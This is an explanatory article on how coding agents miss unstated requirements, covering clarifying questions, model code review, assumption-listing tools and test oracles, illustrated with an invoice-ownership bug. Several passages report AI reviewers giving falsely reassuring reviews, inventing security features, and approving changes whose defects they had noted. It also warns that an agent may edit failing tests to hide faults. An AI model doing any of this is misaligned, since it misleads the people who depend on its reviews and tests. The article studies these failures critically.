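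The client's answers raised success rates in SWE-Clar, where the instructions told agents to clarify before writing any code. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 6% to 49% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 5% to 39%, which closed 62% and 52% of the gap to their rates with complete requirements. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 67% of tasks. When Li and colleagues quizzed agents on requirements the client had fully explained, the agents still got 3% to 6% of them wrong, depending on the model.

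Every question also takes up the user's time, and users can't answer some of them. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, point out that a user can probably say which web address appears in an error message, but not which internal logic failed. They trained a small model to produce relevant questions that users could answer. It produced 3.0 questions per problem, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, but the coding agent was equally successful with either set of answers.

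In all these experiments, the answers came from a prepared text, usually through a language model playing the user. A real employee has no such text and may misremember, invent an answer or realise from the question that they have never thought about the matter. The experiments therefore show that models can retrieve details that someone already had in writing, which is easier than helping a person discover their own unstated assumptions.

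### Supplying knowledge of the project

A coding agent can find some of the answers without asking the user. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models explored the existing code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Claude Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much with about four questions per problem as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. Exploring the code this way works only if the agent realises that it is missing information.

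Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, give an example where it did not. Their agent had to write a function that sets up a search engine for a language model. They gave it all the existing code that the function depended on, along with a summary of what that code does. The result ran without errors and failed every test, because it broke two unwritten contracts:

- The project puts each user's question into a standard template before converting it into numbers for comparison. The stored texts have to go through the same template, or they will not match the questions properly. The agent converted them as they were.
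- Other parts of the program look up which language model to use in a shared register. The agent passed the model to the search engine but did not enter it in the register, so those other parts would have fallen back on a default model.

The agent never looked for either rule or showed any sign of suspecting a gap. Jiang and colleagues say that the code doesn't state these rules anywhere. It does contain traces of them, because one part applies the template to questions and others consult the register. Someone who read those parts with the right question in mind could have worked out the rules, so they are not quite domain conventions by the definition used here.

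Their remedy is to let the agent practise on functions whose correct behaviour is known:

1. The system picks existing functions that contain business rules or connect to many other parts of the project. It deletes the body of each and keeps the name, inputs and description.
2. The agent rewrites the function. The system runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ.
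3. The agent has up to three rounds to remove the differences. If any remain, it sees the original.
4. It writes down what it has learned, including the situation in which each lesson applies. The system attaches the lesson to that function and to related ones.
5. When the agent later opens any of this code during real work, the lesson appears automatically, so the agent doesn't need to know that it should search for it.

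With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model, the share of tasks solved rose from 19.1% to 32.1%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reading the source code can't replace practice. But in their comparison, an agent that drew its lessons directly from the source solved 27.5%, so roughly two thirds of the gain did not require practice. Much of the benefit may come from showing the agent a lesson at the right moment. The gain also varied widely by model, from 26.8 points for GPT-5.5 (16.0% to 42.8%) to 1.5 points for Qwen3.6-Plus (26.0% to 27.5%).

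Practice takes extra computation, though only once per project, and it requires a project with working functions. It also treats those functions as the standard for correct behaviour. If the company's existing pages all show orders and payments without checking who owns them, an agent that practises on them will learn to leave out the check.

When an old system is translated into a new programming language, the old code already contains every rule the system enforces, but a coding agent can still leave many of them out. Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, had an agent translate 12 features of a shopping mall management system from Visual Basic 6 to C#. They counted 331 rules and database operations in the old code. The agent reproduced 70% of them overall, 92% for simple features and 47% for the most complex ones. Of the 100 it failed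 to reproduce, it implemented six incorrectly and omitted the other 94, in some cases leaving out whole neighbouring modules that were available to it.

The agent tended to carry over explicit rules, such as those written as validation steps, and to lose implicit ones. For example, it lost a short condition in a database query that kept invalid records off the brand list, and a value loaded at startup that protected certain codes from deletion. Alves and colleagues did not count explicit and implicit rules separately, so this contrast is based on only a few cases, but it fits their finding that the agent did best where the old code kept its rules together. They advise developers to state important restrictions explicitly.

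Business records can mislead an agent as well. In Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues' *Era by Eon* (2026), agents with access to all of a simulated company's systems answered questions about its customers. One customer's contract record showed a service credit of 0%, but a salesperson had promised a credit on a recorded call, and under that promise the customer was owed 15%. The best agent answered such questions correctly in 18 of 24 attempts, and four of the six models never got more than six right. These agents weren't writing programs, but an agent asked to write one that calculates credits would face the same contradictory records.

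### Why no list is complete

Even a patient person with a good checklist can't list every condition that an action depends on. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, called this the qualification problem. In a 1980 paper, he gave the example of a rowing boat, which people can use to cross a river if it has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. People can always add another condition, but a rule that included many of them would be almost impossible to apply, because somebody would have to confirm each one before getting into the boat.

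Like Jackson's point about exceptions, McCarthy's argument applies even to a single rule. "A customer may read their own invoice" sounds complete, but the company may want an exception if the account is frozen or the invoice is still a draft. McCarthy observed that people cope by assuming a boat works unless they know of something that prevents it, and change their minds if they see a leak. He formalized this reasoning as circumscription, which treats the known obstacles as the only ones.

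A request can likewise state a default and the known exceptions. Some exceptions will always be missing, so it is better to choose the default whose failures people notice. If the default is to return the invoice, a missing exception lets a stranger read it, and probably nobody reports the problem. If the default is to refuse, a missing exception locks out someone with a good reason to look, such as the customer's accountant, who will complain.

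### An order for the questions

Questions about purpose should come first. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents a missing piece of information at different points in a task. In one set of tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks. Agents that learned it after a tenth of the work succeeded on 78%, but this fell to 50% when they learned it after three tenths, and learning it after seven tenths gave no benefit. Information about input data was less valuable at first, but its value declined more gradually. The number of tasks was small, and the rest of the order below is a judgement that no experiment has tested.

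1. **What is the result for, and what would be the worst mistake?** Customers want to check what they owe. The worst mistake would be to show one customer's charges to another.
2. **Who may use it, and on whose data?** Customers may read their own invoices. The function refuses everything else unless somebody adds an exception.
3. **What should a refusal look like?** It should be the same whether the invoice belongs to someone else or doesn't exist. Otherwise, a customer could find out which numbers are in use.
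4. **What does the project already do?** The agent can check whether each invoice names an account and whether other pages restrict access. It should report what it finds before copying it, because the existing code may be wrong.
5. **What does only someone in the business know?** The accounts department might explain that a parent company may read its subsidiaries' invoices.
6. **What does the rule take for granted about the world?** It assumes that only the customer uses the customer's login, which is false for the firm whose former bookkeeper still knows the password.
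7. **Which examples would separate the possible readings?** At least one should end in a refusal.

The person can answer the questions about purpose, access and refusals in a few minutes, and the agent can do most of the work on the existing code. Asking the accounts department takes longer, but no amount of reading code can replace it. CONTRA's criterion is a sensible one for stopping: a further question is worth the trouble only if its plausible answers would change the program. The employee's request might now read:

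> Return an invoice only if it belongs to the logged-in customer or to one of that customer's subsidiaries. Otherwise, answer "No such invoice", whether or not the number exists. If customer 12 asks for invoice 117, which is theirs, return it. If customer 12 asks for invoice 500, which belongs to customer 50, answer "No such invoice".

The request leaves out the bookkeeper because this function can't identify who is typing the password. The firm has to change the password and give each employee a separate login.

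## Reviewing generated code for the assumptions it makes

The employee in the invoice example now has a two-line function that passes every test. Before using it, they can read the code themselves, ask a model to review it, or ask a model to list the decisions in the code that the request did not require. An ordinary review requires the model to judge what is wrong, while a list of decisions only requires it to report what the code does beyond the request, so the employee can judge whether they wanted that.

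### Reading the change

A reader can look for unstated assumptions by asking how the program uses each input, why each constant has its value, and who may see or change each record.

The invoice function takes a customer and a number but uses only the number. A reader who asks why it takes the customer is close to discovering the ownership rule. If the model had left the customer out of the function, that clue would be missing too.

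Engineers don't seem to skim code just because they think a machine wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software engineers as they reviewed four short Python files. Some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool, although people had written all of the original code. Each passage carried the label for some engineers and not for others, so any difference in their gaze came from the label. The engineers looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. Their eyes moved in steps of about the same length with or without the label, which the researchers treat as a sign of equal thoroughness. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not count how many the engineers found, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped them find more.

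The label also displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 engineers used the prompt in their review. Some checked the code against it as the requirement. This can show where the code departs from the prompt, but not what the prompt left out. For example, the invoice function does what a request to return the invoice with a given number asks for, so this check would find no fault with it.

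Reviewers can judge the code better by comparing it with the program's purpose. An O'Reilly article on AI-driven development describes an app that its author had a coding agent build to work out when to leave home for a bus in Brooklyn. The app predicted the wait correctly, but for a bus going the opposite way, because the agent had used the wrong stop's identifier. Nothing in the code looked faulty. If the author had written down that the app was for catching the B69 towards Kensington, a reviewer could have checked whether the stop matched that purpose. The author also recommends stating what the software must never do, such as let one user delete another's data.

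The article's advice is sound, and following it takes only a sentence or two. But its claim that no AI reviewer could catch such errors from the code alone is too strong, since a reviewer could notice that the invoice function never uses the customer. The article's author also promotes a tool for working out requirements.

### What a model finds when asked for a review

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how many known bugs models find in an ordinary review. The team, from Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft, built a benchmark, CRBugBench, from the histories of 98 open-source projects. They traced bugs that people had confirmed and fixed to the changes that introduced them. In half of the 1,000 tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the project accepted the change, and in the other half people found it only afterwards.

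A reviewing agent received the change and the project as it stood at the time, but wasn't told that there was a bug. It listed its findings, most severe first, and three other models judged whether any of the first five described the known bug. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 47.7% of tasks. Five months later, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 71.9%, taking about ten minutes and costing about $3 per change. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that people found later.

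The same agents' performance fell by as much as 25.5% on 800 tasks from two large private projects at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the company's tasks were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. To recognise the others, a reviewer had to read other files, know something about the project or run the program. This difference accounts for only about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have done better on the open-source tasks because some of those projects were in their training data, which cannot be true of the private ones.

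Agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but described the actual bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in about 8% of them. Sometimes they relied on the author's account of the code. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the description of the change both gave a condition's intended behavior. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. In another task, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

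These results probably overstate how well the reviewers catch unstated assumptions, because CRBugBench can include only bugs that somebody eventually noticed and described. A bug that let a company's customers read one another's invoices for years would not be in the benchmark if nobody had reported it.

### Questions the model can answer but does not raise

A model may overlook a problem that it can explain when asked directly. *The Bug That Shipped*, a March 2026 Vagabond Research blog post by an author writing as KatanaLarp, reports how well five models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5) reviewed code they had just written. The author ran more than 3,700 trials on ten programming tasks, each with a well-known way of failing in real use. When asked for an open review, the models caught about 13% of the serious failures that depend on how a program is deployed,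 but they explained the failure every time they were asked a pointed question about it.

One task was to write a function that retries a failed web request. The models' code waited one second before the second attempt and two before the third. If a payment service breaks down while 1,000 clients are using it, they all retry at the same times, which can make it fail again. The usual remedy is to add a random amount to each wait. Open reviews identified the problem between 4% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. When asked "What happens if 1,000 clients hit this simultaneously?", every model described the failure and the remedy.

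Another task was to write a program that runs jobs on a schedule. The models added a lock to stop two parts of the program from changing the job list at once. But the lock works only within one running copy of the program. Companies often run two copies to share the load, and each copy would send every email and take every payment. Four of the models never reported this problem in an open review, and the fifth reported it 8% of the time.

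The third example is worse, because the review gave false reassurance. A function that exported a database table to a file first loaded the whole table into memory, but the review described it as handling the rows one at a time. When the author asked about a table with 500 million rows, the models calculated that the function would need about 500 gigabytes of memory and that the program would crash.

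The comparison between 13% and 100% needs some care because the pointed questions gave away much of the answer. Anyone who hears "two instances" in a question about scheduled jobs will think of jobs running twice. A model that predicted disaster in reply to every such question would also score 100%, and the post reports no test that rules this out by asking the same questions about code that already handles the load. The choice of tasks matters too. The author picked known failures, and the models did far better on some errors within the code itself, with Opus 4.6 catching a problem with simultaneous threads 99% of the time. The author also acknowledges that a scheduler that works only as a single copy is fine for a small website. It is wrong only if its assumption about the environment is false, and the request did not mention the environment.

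Even so, the examples show that the models had the relevant knowledge and did not use it. KatanaLarp compares them to an expert witness, who answers the lawyer's questions and volunteers nothing. If so, a good review depends on asking the right question, which seems to leave beginners stuck. They will accept the review as it stands because they don't know enough to ask about 1,000 clients, and anyone who does would have noticed the missing random wait without help.

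Reviewers can look for unstated assumptions by reusing questions, even when they have no particular failure in mind. For example, they can ask what happens when two copies of a program run, which matters for almost any program that sends, charges or deletes something. A team that has had a problem with duplicate payments once can ask this about every later change. The reviewer only needs to recognise whether the situation could arise, not know the answer.

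General encouragement is a poor substitute for naming a specific condition. When Yang and colleagues used a prompt that asked reviewers to be more comprehensive, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate rose by nearly six percentage points, but Opus 5's changed little. The blog post doesn't show that a vague question such as "What could go wrong in production?" would be enough, since its examples all name a specific condition.

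### Rules the model does not know

A question doesn't help if the model has the wrong answer. Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments in which models reviewed short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Each model reviewed every function five times, with a neutral prompt and no specification. For comparison, a program also tested the functions against prewritten examples of correct behaviour.

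The first experiment used five textbook mistakes, such as a search that stops one step too early or a calendar that gets leap years wrong. Claude found all of them in every review.

In the second, the code broke rules of a trade. At first, the description at the top of each function stated the rule. Zietsman realised that this gave the reviewer a specification to compare the code with, replaced the descriptions with neutral ones and ran the reviews again.

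| Function | Planted bug | Reviews that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance premium for part of a year | Always divides by 365 days | 5 of 5 |
| Tax in bands | Charges one rate on the whole amount | 5 of 5 |
| Aircraft maintenance | Waits for both limits, hours and flights, when either should be enough | 5 of 5 |
| Share dilution | Bases the option pool on the company's value after the investment, not before | 4 of 5 |
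| Interest rate between two dates | Interpolates linearly, not log-linearly | 0 of 5 |

The first three bugs leave signs in the code, such as a fixed 365, which many programmers would distrust. The interest-rate function has no such sign. Suppose the rate is 2% at one year and 8% at three years. A straight line between the two rates gives 5% at two years, while a straight line between their logarithms gives 4%. Both methods are reasonable, and only the market's convention makes one of them wrong. In all five reviews, Claude raised a concern about whether the data was in order, not about the interpolation method, and declared the function correct.

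The third experiment used rules from five other trades and four reviewing tools: Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, which runs on a Claude model.

| Rule | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserve | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the day in gas trading | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
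| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

International rules require a jet to keep 30 minutes of fuel in reserve and a piston-engined aircraft 45. The faulty function swapped the two figures. In all five of its reviews, Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule. It would probably have given the same confident answer if asked directly about the reserves. All four tools missed the medical coding rule that a code for an external cause, such as an accident, can't be the main diagnosis.

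An unused piece of code in the gas-trading function hinted at the bug. When Zietsman removed it, Amazon Q's score fell from five out of five to two. In one early run, Gemini found the specification files on the computer and read them before answering, so Zietsman made those files inaccessible and repeated the reviews.

The prewritten examples caught every bug, but this is weak evidence because their author knew where the bugs were. Zietsman acknowledges this and calls the experiments directional. Each experiment used five functions selected to test a hypothesis, so the results can't show how often reviewers miss such rules in practice.

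Zietsman argues that without a specification, a model reviewing generated code can only check the code against itself, but the tables don't support so strong a claim. In the third experiment, 57 of the 100 reviews found the bug without a specification, because the models had learned something about gas trading and ships' numbers in training. Gemini also caught an error that the other three models missed, so a second reviewer from another company can be worthwhile, though different models may share some failures. The argument is more convincing for a rule that nobody has published, such as which subsidiaries' invoices a parent company may read.

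The accident with the descriptions suggests stating such a rule in a comment at the top of the function, so that the reviewer can compare the code with the rule without already knowing it. But the Selenium case in CRBugBench shows that a model can also take such a comment as proof that the code follows the rule. The instructions to the reviewer should therefore say that comments are claims to check against the code.

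### Listing the decisions the request did not require

If the person doesn't know what to ask and the model doesn't know the rule, they can still divide the work differently. The model reports what the code does, and the person says whether it is right. Wu built AssumptionMiner to do this. It works as follows:

1. A model writes code in response to the request.
2. A second prompt shows a model the request and the code. It asks for every design decision that the request did not require, with a realistic alternative for each.
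3. The model writes each decision up as a record, with a category, a description, a reason, the alternatives, and ratings of its confidence and of how serious the decision is.
4. The tool links each record to the lines of code that carry out the decision.
5. The person confirms the decision or chooses an alternative. In the second case, a model rewrites the linked lines.

Wu's function for finding two numbers with a given sum produces four records. The record on what happens when no pair exists lists two alternatives to the empty list, a special "nothing" value and an error. A person who had never thought about missing pairs can choose among the three options in seconds.

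Wu sorts assumptions into six categories. The table shows, for each category, how many of Wu's 180 generated programs had at least one such assumption and which of the four records belong there.

| Category | Programs with at least one | In the two-number function |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 86% | None listed |
| Error policy | 81% | Stops at the first pair; returns an empty list if there is none |
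| Performance | 76% | Uses more memory to save time |
| Data format | 75% | Returns positions, not the numbers |
| Persistence (what the program stores, and where) | 4% | None listed |
| Security, including access control | 3% | None listed |

To score the tool, Wu compared its records with a reference list for each program. Precision is the share of the tool's records that match the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that the tool found. F1 combines them:

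F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect list and low if either precision or recall is low. The best combination of openly available models had a precision of 0.810 and a recall of 0.823, for an F1 of 0.816.

This score is less impressive than it sounds, because a tool could do just as well without reading any code. A record counted as a match if it had the right category, whatever its description said, and the four common categories occur in many of the programs. A tool that always listed one assumption from each of the four would make 720 guesses, and Wu's percentages imply that about 572 of them would match one of the 676 assumptions in the reference lists. That gives a precision of 0.79, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of about 0.82.

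Wu also reports a stricter score, which counts a description only if it names the same decision as the reference list. The best combination scored 0.66. This figure is more meaningful, since a person can't act on being told only that a program contains some error policy. However, a program judged whether two descriptions matched, and it agreed with human judgement on 24 of 30 pairs. GPT-4o wrote the reference lists. Two developers checked the entries for 30 of the programs, but they judged only what GPT-4o had listed, so the tool lost no points for missing an assumption that GPT-4o had overlooked.

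The scores are least informative about cases like the invoice function. Only five of the 676 assumptions concerned security, and the open models' F1 for those was about 0.5 even on the lenient measure. The models also produced false claims about security features, including one that login tokens expired after an hour when the code set no expiry. The tested models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

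Rewriting only the linked lines was the weakest part of the system. About 17% of the revised programs did not compile, often because the change affected lines elsewhere. When a model edited the whole program, all of them compiled. It therefore makes sense to keep the list but have the model revise the entire program.

Even an imperfect list has an advantage over the employee's own search for assumptions, because the employee would reject "any logged-in customer can read any invoice" on sight. But the list could be long. Wu's programs averaged 11 lines and 3.8 assumptions. At that rate, a 1,000-line program would have about 350, so the employee needs to see the serious ones first.

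### False alarms, and warnings that come with approval

A reviewer can bring unstated assumptions of its own. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether a piece of code met a requirement, without letting them run anything. They used over 700 tasks, each with a correct and a faulty version. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain its answer and propose a correction. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 26% to 36%. Both models accepted fewer of the faulty programs with the longer prompt, but they had accepted only 2% with the shorter one.

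The models gave reasons for 4,190 of these mistaken rejections. In nearly half, they reported a logic error that did not exist. In another 14%, they criticised the code for breaking a requirement that was not in the task.

A good reviewer of the invoice function would also add a requirement. The employee's request doesn't mention ownership, so the comment "this should check whose invoice it is" looks just like a false alarm, and only someone who knows the business can tell the difference. If a team trains or instructs its reviewer to stop adding requirements, it will get fewer false alarms, but it will also lose the comments that could expose its unstated assumptions.

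Later models with access to tools raise fewer false alarms. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. All the changes passed the project's usual tests. Stricter tests and a check by the authors classified 55 of them as wrong. The reviewers could read the whole project and run code. These are the results at the highest of the three effort settings in the study:

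| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 (11%) |

At the lowest setting, the models accepted between 65% and 78% of the wrong changes. However, many of the changes counted as wrong had failed tests of behaviour that the original problem report may not have required. A model reviewed the tests and classified the behaviour as required by the report in only six cases, not required in 32 and unclear in 14. Opus accepted one of the six changes that failed tests of required behaviour. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, and no person checked the model's classifications.

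Across all models and settings, reviewers accepted wrong changes 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their written comments described the very defect that the stricter tests detect. In 18 of the 27 false alarms, the reviewer had found a real defect that the project's official solution shares. Shen and colleagues cannot tell why reviewers approved changes whose defects they had described, but one plausible reason is that the reviewers thought the behaviour was not required. If so, they settled a question that belonged to the project's owners, and people who look only at the verdict would not know that the question had come up.

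### How a machine's review affects the person who reads it

Models and people notice different things, so a team might expect to catch more bugs by using both. Yang and colleagues put the combined success rate of human reviewers and the best agent at 82.1%. They built the benchmark so that people had caught half of the bugs, and the agent caught 64.2% of the other half. The calculation assumes that people would have found the same bugs if they had seen the agent's review.

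An experiment with an older model casts doubt on that. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 versions of small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers worked unaided in a third of the reviews and started from a GPT-4 review in another third. In the rest, they started from a review that the researchers had prepared to list every planted problem but presented as a machine's work.

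Developers who worked unaided found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from GPT-4's review also reported 50%, although the review had already given them 42% on average. They reported more problems overall, but the additional ones were mostly minor, and they saved no time. They also concentrated on the places GPT-4 had pointed out, and as a group commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for the unaided developers.

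Current models would review code better than GPT-4 did, so developers would probably identify more of the planted problems. But a better review may not stop people from concentrating on the problems it lists, since even developers who received the complete review did this. This is a serious drawback for finding unstated assumptions, because the person is there to contribute information the machine can't have, and is less likely to think of it while checking the machine's comments. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the machine's review only after people have written their own.

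Developers may not like that order. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, a 2025 study at the Swedish company WirelessCar, developers tried one tool that presented its review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code, and such preferences are a poor guide to what developers will overlook.

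None of these experiments measured how many unstated assumptions people find in code that a model wrote. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written changes, calls for controlled studies of how this work affects reviewers, including whether they tire or defer too readily to the AI.

### A review procedure

The procedure below starts with the person's own reading because of Tufano and colleagues' results. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole. It works best on small changes, since agents in CRBugBench found fewer bugs as changes grew larger or mixed different kinds of work.

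1. **Write down the purpose and the worst mistake,** if nobody did so before the model generated the code.
2. **Read the code before seeing any machine's comments.** Ask what the program does with each input and why each constant has its value. The employee may notice here that the function never uses the customer.
3. **Ask a model for the decisions that the request did not require.** For each one, it should quote the line responsible, name an alternative and give an input for which the two would behave differently. The quotation makes invented features easier to spot. A missing check has no line of its own, so the model should quote the line that would need it. The employee marks each decision as right, wrong or unimportant, or as one for somebody else to settle.
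4. **Ask about specific situations.** What happens if customer 12 requests invoice 500? What if two copies of the program run, if there are a thousand times as many invoices, or if the database stops answering halfway through?
5. **Supply the rules of the trade and have the model check each one.** Some rules will have to come from the accounts department. For published rules, such as fuel reserves, give the model the official text and don't rely on its memory. It should run the code where it can and treat comments as claims to test.
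6. **Ask for an open review last, and read the comments even if the verdict is favourable.** Each criticism should come with an input that shows the failure. If the input does what the reviewer says, the person still has to decide whether the program should behave differently.
7. **Add every decision that matters to the specification.** Then have the model revise the whole program, and repeat the relevant questions on the new version.

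If a team is short of time to review a large change, it can start with the code that handles money or personal data, or that does something irreversible.

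## Writing tests for errors no one has in mind

People review a change once, but they can rerun a test every time the program changes. A test needs an input and an expected result. To catch the fault in the invoice function, the employee would have to choose an input such as customer 12 requesting invoice 500, and expect a refusal.

Someone who misunderstands the problem can miss an input or write down the wrong expected result. The employee never thought of that input. A colleague who believed that all customers share all invoices might try it, but would write down invoice 500 as the expected result. That test would be worse than no test, because it passes on the faulty function and starts to fail when somebody fixes it.

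### Who knows the right answer

The oracle problem is testers' name for the difficulty of deciding what a program should have done. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, examined the belief that testers can routinely tell whether an output is correct, and named it the oracle assumption. The assumption fails when people write a program to find an answer they don't know, when a program produces more output than anyone can check, and when a tester misunderstands the problem and compares the output with the wrong specification. For example, the colleague who thinks customers share invoices can check any output in seconds, but will check it against the wrong rule.

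*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) sorts 694 publications on the subject by what is used to judge whether an output is correct. The table applies the paper's four categories to the case where customer 12 asks for invoice 500 and gets it.

| Source of the verdict | Publications | Verdict on the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| A formal specification | 317 | Wrong, if the specification includes ownership |
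| Something that already exists, such as an older version or the documentation | 245 | Right, if the older version has the same fault |
| Signs of obvious failure, such as a crash | 76 | Nothing wrong, since the function doesn't crash |
| A person, because no automatic oracle is available | 56 | Wrong, as soon as the employee sees the case |

Barr and colleagues describe the person as the final source of such verdicts, because people know unwritten expectations, norms and facts about their field. But the employee doesn't have time to look at 10,000,000 combinations. Cem Kaner, who taught software testing, also points out in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that relying on an oracle can lead to a miss, where a faulty program seems to pass, or to a false alarm.

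### Why coverage cannot reveal a missing line

Many teams judge their tests by line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. The body of the invoice function has only one line, and each of the employee's three tests runs it, so coverage is 100%. A corrected version, leaving aside subsidiaries and numbers that don't exist, might look like this:

```
def get_invoice(customer, number):
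    if owner[number] != customer:
        return "No such invoice"
    return invoices[number]
```

With the check added, the same three tests run the condition and the last line but never the refusal, so they cover only two of the three lines in the body. The faulty function scores higher because it lacks the line that the tests would have missed. A coverage report can show that the refusal is untested only after someone has written the check.

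Stricter measures have the same limitation. Branch coverage requires the tests to exercise both outcomes of every decision in the code, but the faulty function contains no decisions. In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to the program and counts how many of them make a test fail. The employee's tests would fail if the tool changed the function to return the next invoice, but the missing check would go undetected because the tool has no check to remove.

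Coverage is still informative in some settings. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 models write tests for 318 Java functions that had once contained a real bug. When shown the repaired function, models whose tests had higher average branch coverage tended to catch more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was weak when the models were shown the faulty function instead. A person checking generated code is usually in this second situation, since they don't yet know if the code is right.

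### How an error in the code enters the expected result

One of these Java functions compares two pieces of text and should return true if they contain the same characters. Java has several ways of storing text, and the faulty version returned false whenever the two pieces were stored differently. Zhao and colleagues gave the same model each version in turn, with the same instructions. From the repaired version, it wrote a test that expected "abc" stored in one way to equal "abc" stored in another. From the faulty version, it wrote a test with the same input that expected them to differ. The model had chosen an input that could expose the bug, but it copied the bug into the expected result.

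Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often this matters. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten solutions to each of many Python tasks, and kept faulty ones. Each model then wrote tests both in the conversation where it had produced the faulty code and in a new conversation where it saw only the task description. A test counted as finding the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one.

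Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code found about 14% of the faults. Tests that they wrote from the description alone found 25%. Other arrangements that included the code also did worse than the description alone:

| What the model worked from | Change in faults found, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The conversation in which it had written the code | −11.7 |
| The description and the code, in a new conversation | −13.2 |
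| The code alone | −15.1 |
| The code, with step-by-step reasoning first | −13.4 |
| The code, with questions to verify its tests afterwards | −13.4 |
| The code, with a summary of it first | −15.5 |

When the models had the code, they made little use of the description, which added only about two points. Writing more tests didn't help either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the description alone and 7,789 when it had to verify its work, but the larger set found fewer faults. Line coverage was between 95% and 99% in both main arrangements.

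The expected results seem to explain this. Konstantinou and colleagues distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, and detects the fault if its expected result is also right. Tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults than the others, yet they detected the most. Seeing the code may even have helped the models choose inputs that trigger faults, but it led them to expect the wrong results.

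The request "write tests for this code" leaves unstated whether the code can be assumed correct. Programmers often want regression tests, which record what a program does now so that later changes don't alter it by accident. For these tests, the program's current output is the right expected result, provided the program is correct. Someone who wants to find faults can't take that for granted. Konstantinou and colleagues note that most earlier tools for generating tests assume the code is correct, so they can't reveal its faults. A coding agent that can also edit failing tests may remove the evidence of a fault by changing the expected result.

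The 14% and 25% detection rates are for unusually hard faults. Konstantinou and colleagues left out programs that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, then kept only the hardest remaining fault for each task. The comparison is more reliable than either figure, because the researchers ran both kinds of test on the same faults. It also held when they made the descriptions vaguer, so a rough request is apparently still a better basis for tests than faulty code. But even the tests written without the code missed three quarters of these faults.

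### When the input is right and the test still misses

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, examined triggering and detection more closely. They collected 73,785 faulty programs, about half of which went wrong on at least a third of the available tests. Because ordinary testing would find many of these quickly, they kept only faults that fewer than a quarter of the tests triggered, and took the hardest for each task and model, which left 6,066.

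Researchers assembled sets of tests from a large pool of model-written tests, with each set achieving the pool's full line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. On average, these sets triggered 32% to 39% of the faults, depending on the measure, but detected only 1% to 2%. In most cases where a test reached the fault, it had the wrong expected result or checked the wrong thing.

The researchers then helped the models considerably by giving them inputs already known to trigger a fault, hiding the faulty code, and asking for new expected results based on the task description. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. In the best case it rose from 1% to 28.6%, so the tests still missed most faults. The improvement appeared only in sets chosen by mutation testing. The paper attributes this to the inputs not having changed, but that explanation applies equally to the other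 sets.

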